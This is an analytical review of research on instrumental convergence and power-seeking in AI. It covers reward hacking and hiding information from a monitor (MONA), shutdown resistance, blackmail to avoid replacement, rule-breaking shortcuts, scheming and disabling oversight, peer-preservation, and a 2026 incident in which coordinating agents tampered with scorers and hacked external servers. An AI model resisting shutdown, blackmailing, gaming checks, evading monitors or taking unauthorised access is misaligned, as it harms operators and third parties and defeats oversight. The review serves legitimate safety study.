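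*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) reviews the economic research and what it means for policy. In a separate study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and other economists found that profit margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. We would expect this if the software had learned to avoid competition. But firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and the economists had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations were using it. The data can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or whether their designers had written rules that led to higher prices.

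### Changing the horizon directly

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the effect of the horizon more directly in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent a system from setting up a trick at one step and benefiting from it later. The system learns to maximize only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn to do things that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

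Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. The one closest to an off switch, and the only one without a language model, is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent can push boxes into a hole. The grid has 16 squares in most of the experiments. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box, push another into the hole, and then push in the first box too.

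The agent would score 0.92 if it delivered one box in 8 steps, and 1.80 if it blocked the camera and delivered both boxes in 20 steps. But an agent that looked only 10 steps ahead couldn't plan for the second box from the start, so it would have no reason to block the camera.

The agent planned with an explicit and complete model of the grid, working out the best action in each possible state. Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead it looked, from 1 step to 50. When the overseer's approval was accurate, the agent could do the task as intended by looking only one step ahead. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but over a range of horizons it still did the task well without blocking the camera.

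This experiment comes close to the ideal test, which would lengthen a narrow system's horizon and see whether it starts to protect its off switch. A longer horizon led the agent to block the camera that would have stopped it, while its available actions, its model of the grid and its lack of other skills stayed the same. Blocking the camera is clearly an instrumental goal, because the agent gets no points for it. But the camera ends the episode automatically when the task is done. No person decides to turn the agent off, so the agent doesn't have to predict how anyone will respond.

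The other two settings use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they aren't evidence about narrow systems. They do show what happens when the horizon changes in a system that is already broad. Each task has only two steps:

- Programming. The model writes tests for a piece of code, then writes the code. It gets a reward for correct tests and another if the code passes them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times, then code that did little more than pass it. With MONA, it got a lower reward in training but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.
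- Loan decisions. The model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision using only the summary. In the invented data, the right answer always matches nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it scored about 0.4.

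In both tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used the same starting model and rewards for both methods. The methods differed mainly in whether a reward at the second step could influence what the model learned to do at the first. The model's breadth alone didn't produce the trick, but adding a two-step horizon was enough.

The method also failed in a version of the loan task where the overseer's approval depended on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used the summary to make a decision. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality, this time to the copy. As in the experiments with population-based training, limiting the system's own horizon didn't help when another part of the training process depended on later outcomes.

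MONA doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. A system could also try to deceive the overseer about how useful its current action is. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model might have learned a character that leads it to cheat without any incentive from this training.

### Influence within a domain and beyond it

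The systems differed greatly in their horizons and in how much they could observe, but each learned to influence something that affected its later rewards:

| Study | Horizon | What the system could observe | What it learned to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Up to 240 steps, with a discount factor of 0.998 | Nearby objects and agents | Boxes, ramps and opponents |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | 30 recommendations | Numbers of articles shown and clicked | Simulated users' political preferences |
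| Carroll and colleagues | Immediate or long-term engagement | What users had seen and chosen | Simulated users' tastes |
| Krueger and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | One step, extended by the outer loop | Nothing | The agent's own later rewards |
| Calvano and colleagues | Discounted future profits | Recent prices | A competitor's prices |
| Farquhar and colleagues, Camera Dropbox | 1 to 50 steps | The whole grid | The camera that ends the episode |

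Apart from the language models in two of the MONA settings, these systems had almost no breadth. This is strong evidence against the view that a system must be competent in many domains to have any instrumental goals. Most of the systems also lacked an explicit world model, which supports the argument that learned heuristics can sometimes replace planning.

The studies can't show how common such behaviour is. Researchers designed most of these environments so that influencing something would benefit the agents, and gave them the actions to do it. Many other games might have no objects worth locking or opponents worth trapping.

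These experiments are also weak evidence for convergence, because most of them gave the agents only one goal. Baker and colleagues came closest to testing convergence, because they also tried versions of hide-and-seek in which hiders ate food or guarded it. The hiders learned to control boxes in each version, but the world contained so few objects that almost any successful strategy would probably have involved the boxes.

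The results also don't show whether a narrow system would try to act outside its domain. The hiders never tried to take over more of OpenAI's computers, but they couldn't have done so by pushing boxes, and nothing they observed indicated that the computers existed. To test this, researchers would have to give a narrow system some actions outside its task and enough information to see the effects of those actions, without making it much more capable in general.

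Whether these systems sought power depends on what "power" means. A hider that controls the ramps can achieve more within the game, so it has power in something like the mathematical sense that Turner and colleagues use. Carlsmith's argument is about power over people and the real-world environment, which an agent could use for many purposes and people might be unable to take back. The hiders' control of the ramps ended with the game, and OpenAI could stop the experiment at any time.

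Recommenders and pricing algorithms are harder to classify, because their domains include real people once companies deploy them. A recommender that could choose only the next article might still change how someone voted. Its effects would extend far beyond its domain, even though it had no representation of elections and could use its influence only to get more clicks. Such a system could seriously harm people, but they could still turn it off without resistance.

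## Experiments with language models

Language models are far broader than systems such as the hide-and-seek agents. They have learned from text about off switches, cloud bills, office politics and blackmail, and developers now connect them to tools that let them act on computers. A model's breadth stays the same from one test to the next, so it can't explain why the model resists shutdown in one test and accepts it in another. The cause must be something that changed, such as the model's goal, how much of its task was left, the information it had about its own future, or how its developers had trained it.

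### Explanations other than instrumental reasoning

A model may resist shutdown because it has inferred that it can't finish its task once it is off. It might also resist because language models learn by predicting human-written text, which includes many stories in which a threatened computer fights back. A third possibility is that it is following the prompt as it interprets it.

Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. Her first example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his version, GPT-4 hired a human to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls his account of the experiment wildly misleading.

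*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports a small test of the imitation explanation. With longer prompts, 10 out of 12 models used more self-preservation language, which the paper attributes to the influence of human writing about survival. But such language doesn't show that a model would act to survive, and a longer prompt may also give a model more to reason about.

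These explanations predict different behavior. A model that reasons about its task should resist shutdown if shutdown would interrupt the task and accept it once the task is done, even if the prompt is blandly worded. If models imitate stories, whether they resist should depend more on threats to their existence than on whether resisting serves any goal. If they are trying to follow the prompt, clearer instructions should change what they do.

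### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Unlike a chess engine, these models could understand the warning and act on it using ordinary computer commands.

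Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task, and to 2% only when the message put this instruction above any other.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90% even with the strengthened instructions. The two figures may come from different versions of the test. Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

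That detail comes from a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety. The participant repeated the test on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Palisade had found that o4-mini, with a system prompt that included an instruction to allow shutdown, resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs (95% confidence interval 20.9% to 26.1%). The participant found resistance in 15% of 100 runs (8% to 22%). With clearer instructions based on Google DeepMind's, there was no resistance in another 100 runs, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

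Those clearer instructions come from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, in which the company's interpretability team built a similar test for its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade. A model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking through its files first counted as a failure. The team ran each condition 1,000 times:

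| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, which complied every time in 500 runs of each. It didn't test Grok 4, whose behavior had been hardest to change in Palisade's experiments.

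Palisade Research later moved the test to a physical robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room with a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

### A survival drive or a means to an end

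The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. The user had asked the model to do the maths problems and to comply with the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. Whenever Gemini didn't comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress.

A commenter on the write-up objected that this is what instrumental convergence looks like. On this view, a model can recognise that staying switched on would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, compliance with clear instructions would not show that this reasoning was absent.

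One of the investigators distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence in reply. In the narrow kind, a model reasons that shutdown would prevent it from completing its current task. In the general kind, a model tends to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, a tendency it might acquire through training. The investigator thought that the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, was enough to explain the results. The commenter didn't see a real difference, arguing that a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

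The last row of the table is the most informative. The model had no special instruction to put shutdown first, but it accepted shutdown every time once its task was done. This is strong evidence against a general survival drive in this test, but it is what we would expect from a model that, like Russell's coffee robot, resists shutdown only when shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. The result is also harder to explain as imitation of stories, because threatened computers in fiction don't usually stop trying to survive once they finish a task.

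It doesn't prove that the models were reasoning about means and ends, though. Chin relays Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and coding rewards models for getting round obstacles more than for following instructions. This could leave a model with a habit of pushing on until it has an answer, and that habit would also have no effect after the last problem. Some models may also have treated the task as a game. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. After the team added the instruction to allow shutdown, that figure rose to 89% of the remaining failures.

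Information about a model's future seems to affect its resistance to shutdown only when its instructions don't clearly give shutdown priority. Chin reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more when told they would never run again. In DeepMind's test, where the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, the prospect of being wiped and replaced made no difference.

### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

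Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models a stronger reason to interfere with their operators. According to Chin, the researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company and gave them ordinary business goals and access to its email. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals. Instructing the models not to blackmail people or leak information reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

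The study also tested goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. If the company is changing direction and will switch off a model that has the old goal, the model can protect that goal by staying in operation. Bostrom's argument covers this kind of case. But some models also resorted to blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement. If the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, the old model has no instrumental reason to resist. Imitation or a learned attachment to survival is therefore a better explanation for blackmail in that condition, unless the model predicted that its successor would do a worse job.

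Claude was much more likely to blackmail the executive when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly playing along with a story. But the experiment didn't control what the model believed, so something else in a run could have affected both its beliefs and its choice.

Blackmail in these scenarios requires a lot of social knowledge: that the executive wants to hide the affair, that exposure would hurt, and that the executive can stop the shutdown. The data-centre program could have the same reason to stay on, but it would never find blackmail as a way to do so.

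### Making the shortcut useful or useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models in much less dramatic situations. The models worked on seven office-style tasks in a simulated workspace, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. In the budget task, an agent could scale services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval.

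The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version:

| Change | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
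| Block the official procedure | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Keep the shortcut permitted, but make it useless | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| Make the rule vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Describe success as critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Add existential framing to the critical version | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The clearest test of instrumental reasoning in these experiments compared a useful shortcut with a useless one. The agents used the shortcut far more often when it helped. They had permission to use it in both versions, so a willingness to break rules can't explain the difference. Dramatic wording had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models mainly act out stories about threatened machines.

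The models' behaviour before they took the shortcut is also consistent with this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were clearly attempts to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent tried the official procedure first. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and described this as protecting the service. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

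Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained clear signs that the agent suspected a test, though an agent could suspect one without mentioning it. Blocking the official procedure also has a drawback, because it leaves the shortcut as the only way to finish. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official procedure blocked. Three simple changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a clear boundary in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the task was stuck.

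The results show that the usefulness of an action affects whether these models take it, but they are weaker evidence that different goals lead to the same behavior. They give that claim some support, because the seven tasks had different goals and the shortcuts included taking resources and preventing shutdown. However, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose each task so that it contained a useful shortcut, as the designers of the narrow systems' environments had often done.

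### Goals supplied in the prompt

In the office tasks, models had to find a use for power in an ordinary assignment. Other researchers have given models long-term goals that already involve power. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios to test how often five models would scheme, meaning secretly pursue a goal that conflicted with their task. In one scenario, the model is a security auditor at a bank, with the long-term goal of making sure the bank keeps using it.

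The models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when they had neither a long-term goal nor added pressure. Warning them about the consequences of failure, such as being decommissioned, raised this rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised it to between 74% and 81% in the four models that Ruan and colleagues report. Under pressure alone, models often reasoned about scheming but did not act on it.

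This result is weaker support for the importance of a long horizon than it first appears, because the long-term goals were things like self-preservation, self-improvement and influence. A model that tries to stay in use because its prompt gives it that goal is pursuing something close to a final goal. To test instrumental convergence, Ruan and colleagues would have had to assign an unrelated long-term goal, such as reducing the bank's paperwork over ten years, and see whether the models still began to protect their position.

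The rates are also hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during a trial that included a long-term goal and a hint. This raises the overall rates and probably exaggerates the effect of adding a goal. Their automated judge may also be unreliable. When they compared it with human annotators, it had an accuracy and a precision of 83.03% and missed no cases of scheming. This is possible only if the judge labelled every run in the comparison as scheming, so the comparison doesn't show that it can recognise innocent behaviour.

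Other tests have produced much lower rates. According to Elstner, who worked on a 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, models almost never schemed in four realistic settings where survival, resources or protecting a goal could have been useful. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting. Prompts the researchers designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise scheming to high levels, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

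Apollo Research found a similar dependence on the prompt when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Chin reports that o1, when given a strongly worded goal, tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs and to copy itself in about 2%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1%. All these models had broad knowledge with or without a strong goal, so broad knowledge was not enough to make the behaviour common.

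### Survival without a task

If models had a survival drive that didn't depend on a goal, it should appear even when they aren't given one. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. The models received a description of the world and a list of possible actions, but no goal. Each step used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

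When food was plentiful, agents gathered it, reproduced and sometimes shared. In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one added sentence telling the models they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's didn't change. All the attack rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. Attacks in five of six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, so even the large drop for GPT-4o could be chance.

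Another experiment did give the agents a task, which was to fetch treasure from the north. In one version, they had to cross a zone of deadly poison. When the route was safe, all but one of the eight models always complied. With poison in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. If self-preservation depended mainly on better planning or greater capability, we might expect the more capable models to comply less often when the route was poisoned. However, an agent that gives up its life for the treasure could still be reasoning well about its task.

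Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of survival instincts and suggest that models learned them from human writing, which explains the behavior as imitation. The prompt also encouraged role play, with words like "die" and "kill" and a request that the agents describe their thoughts and feelings. The agents had no assigned goal, so survival could not be a means to anything unless the model supplied its own goal. The simulation is therefore better evidence that models can reproduce human ideas about survival than that they seek survival for instrumental reasons.

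### Protecting other models

Imitation may also explain a stranger result from 2026. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI system. They found that models would defy instructions to protect other systems, which they called peer-preservation. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

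Another system's shutdown doesn't usually stop a model from finishing its own task. Instrumental reasoning could still explain why a model protects the other system if that system was useful to it or might help it in return. In comments quoted by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling solidarity among AIs. Fortune also mentions that the models may be copying the way people protect loved ones and strangers. Any of these would explain the resistance to shutdown without depending on the model's own task.

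### Changes during training

Training can change a model's behaviour without much changing its range of abilities. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people, and another model judges the answers.

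Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to 16 successive versions of one model, Olmo 3 7B Think. Its developers had first trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as maths and code. The share of answers that showed instrumental behaviour rose and then fell:

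| Stage of training | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour. Much of the initial rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate fell from 35.5% before preference training to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

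Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to maths and coding problems gives it little reason to gather resources or preserve itself. This fits the earlier point that varied training favours instrumental behaviour only if the behaviour brings reward in many of the training environments. But the evidence is weak. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers from the model at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version of the model. The researchers also cut off answers at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). If later training made the model reason for longer, more of its answers may have been cut off before it described what it would do.

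The test also measures what models write, sometimes in response to leading questions. In one task, the user asks how an AI organising a climate conference would handle sceptics who might cause disruption, and invites the model to include steps that people might not notice. A model that proposes something underhand may just be giving the user what they seem to be asking for.

Anthropic's follow-up to its blackmail study shows how much training can change behaviour in a single scenario. Chin reports that training Claude on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models are at or near zero. Stories about badly behaved AI may therefore have contributed to the blackmail, but the training also included principles, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fiction.

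Chin also notes that Anthropic's researchers later found other bad behaviour in tests of high-risk situations, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin takes this as a sign that the same underlying motive will reappear in another form. That doesn't follow, because a model that helps a user commit fraud may be too obedient rather than protecting its own goal.

### Whether models have a single goal

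Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader objection in 2026. He thinks arguments for power-seeking often contain a hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal and choose its actions purely for their consequences. He argues that Anthropic's research shows real models are much more psychologically complex.

Someone can accept this objection and still think that models have incentives to seek power, even if they rarely act on them. For example, a programming agent could predict that taking over more servers would improve its chances of finishing a project, and still just write the code. Its training may have taught it to work in ways that produce good software, without giving it the goal of maximising the probability that the software exists.

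GPT-5.5's behaviour in the budget task is consistent with this. It could have finished the task by taking another team's credits, but it reported the problem instead. The low rates in realistic settings also suggest that a model can know a great deal about power and usually not seek it.

Amodei's critics reply that choosing actions by their consequences is a very effective way to do difficult things, so developers who want more powerful systems will tend to build ones that choose this way. The commenter on DeepMind's study similarly expects instrumental reasoning to become stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. Researchers could test this prediction about the planning horizon using models of roughly equal breadth.

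If Amodei is right about why language models often refrain from seeking power, a narrow planner with the same opportunities might be more likely to seek it. A language model may have learned many competing motives from human writing and from its later training, while the data-centre program has a single score to maximise.

### Separating breadth from planning

Language models acquire their breadth, their knowledge of human motives and much of their ability to plan from the same training, so any of these could be the cause when a more capable model behaves differently from a weaker one. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, which is why the results on useful shortcuts and on shutdown after a task are so valuable. But breadth is always high in these comparisons, so they can show that it isn't enough to produce the behaviour but can't show whether it is necessary.

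Testing smaller language models helps only a little in separating general intelligence from long-range planning. In the SchemeArena scenarios with a long-term goal, Qwen3-8B schemed in 81% of runs, and Qwen3-32B, with four times as many parameters, schemed in 79%. Even the smaller model can write code, hold a conversation and explain why an executive would want to keep an affair secret, so it is far broader than AlphaZero or a pricing algorithm.

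These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of the planning horizon. The office tasks were all short. DeepMind compared shutdown during a task with shutdown after it, which changed whether the model had anything left to do, but not how far ahead it planned. Farquhar and colleagues did vary the horizon in the tasks they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only from one step to two. A better test would give one model the same tools and instructions for projects of different lengths, and measure how much immediate progress it gave up to avoid being switched off. This would be similar to the match machine's choice between playing its first game and disabling its switch.

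Researchers could also put a narrow planner into one of the office tasks. In the budget task, it would need to represent only the service's running costs, the two teams' credits and whether the official request had gone through. If its actions included the transfer and its score depended only on keeping the service running, it would take the other team's credits whenever nothing else worked, without knowing anything about finance departments or human motives. Unlike a language model, it couldn't read the company's documents and discover that a transfer was possible. The ability to make such discoveries may be the main thing that breadth adds.

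## Incidents in which AI agents took resources their task did not give them

In experiments with language models, researchers usually put the off switch or the shortcut where the model would find it. Agents at two companies have also found and taken resources that nobody had planted for them. The causes of these incidents are harder to identify because nobody controlled the conditions. Companies also have little reason to write about the many runs in which nothing happened.

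### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. Each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Hundreds of these agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of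 them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

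Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

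Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
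| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI emphasizes more that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but on either account the agents were mostly working toward a passing score.

The findings also call for caution because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

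### Access as a means to a passing score

Agents pursuing a narrow goal, a passing score on a hacking test, got through the security of several systems. They gained internet access, a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal, administrator rights over a software service inside OpenAI, and control of servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI says agents also had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July, after the period the investigators studied.

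Much of this resembles the resource acquisition on Bostrom's list. The agents also built shared tools and sought information that might improve their later decisions. Some gained influence over other agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments posted on the message board while it was active.

The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials are especially relevant, because access to either could help with many tasks. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and just hoped to find something interesting. An agent might behave like this because it understands that access tends to be useful, or because it has learned a habit of looking around restricted systems. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and inspect network settings became more common during a training run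 that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced this behaviour. Learned heuristics could therefore also explain the incident.

The incident fits much less well with another of the instrumental goals Bostrom describes, protecting one's final goals from change. One agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face wasn't the system it was supposed to attack, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. The agents may have seen other agents' requests as means to their own ends, but they don't appear to have guarded their original goals closely.

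The incident is also weaker evidence for convergence than the number of agents suggests. The agents had to hack many different programs, but they were all trying to pass the same test and believed the same scorer was blocking them. The evidence would be stronger if agents with unrelated goals, such as designing a bridge and translating a novel, had independently broken into the same servers.

The time available probably mattered. Many of the agents could run for several days, so access they gained on one day could be useful on the next. Carlsmith's coding agent, with its ten-minute deadline, would have had much less reason to start a project like this. OpenAI says that agents using extremely high reasoning effort mainly drove the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as their effort increased. But reasoning effort isn't the same as a planning horizon, because an agent can spend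 days searching for a solution without giving any weight to what happens after the test.

The group could also pursue projects that outlasted its members. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. An agent could start work that produced results only after its own run ended, if it cared about the others' success or had a habit of helping them.

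### Agents that ended their own runs

Some agents risked their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, by trying experiments that could crash their run or permanently break the program they were supposed to hack. Other agents looked for volunteers who had little of their budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. In one early experiment, an agent tried to trigger a reset and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

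Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next, because they had seen the flag before obtaining it in the approved way. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. It agreed after others urged it to go ahead, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

By contrast, another agent had invented a way to send the group information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer, but removed the mechanism minutes before its own submission. It had been considering a more ambitious version, which it estimated had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its submission and would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

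A simple calculation helps to separate an agent that cares only about its own score from one that counts every agent's pass equally. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing if it continues, and ending its run would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. By stopping, it would lose 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain one in total. If it cares only about its own score, it should continue, although it has very little to lose. If it counts every pass equally, it should stop, for a net gain of 0.98 expected passes. Even if its own chance of passing were 60%, stopping would give a net gain of 0.4.

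An agent that believed its own score was lost would therefore have little to lose by sacrificing it, but would still need a reason to help. Some agents seem to have cared about their "peers", and their written reasoning sometimes described helping them as altruistic. Training may also have made the agents more likely to cooperate. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks.

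These sacrifices are consistent with the claim that self-preservation is a convergent instrumental goal, because survival matters only as a means, as it does for Russell's coffee robot. An agent that can no longer pass, or whose goal includes the success of a thousand others, may serve its goal better by ending its run. OpenAI's system shut agents down after they submitted an answer, so even an agent that passed in the normal way would stop running. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have had a reason never to submit.

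But this defence makes it easy to explain any outcome after the fact, by saying that survival was useful to the agents that clung on and not to those that gave up. To avoid this, defenders of the theory need to predict who will volunteer. Agents that expect to pass should refuse more often than agents that think they have already failed, at least if both care mainly about their own scores. The individual cases fit this prediction, but recruiters deliberately approached agents with little to lose, so many volunteers would have had poor prospects even if prospects had no effect on an agent's answer. A better test would compare how agents with similar budgets but different prospects responded to the same request.

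### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

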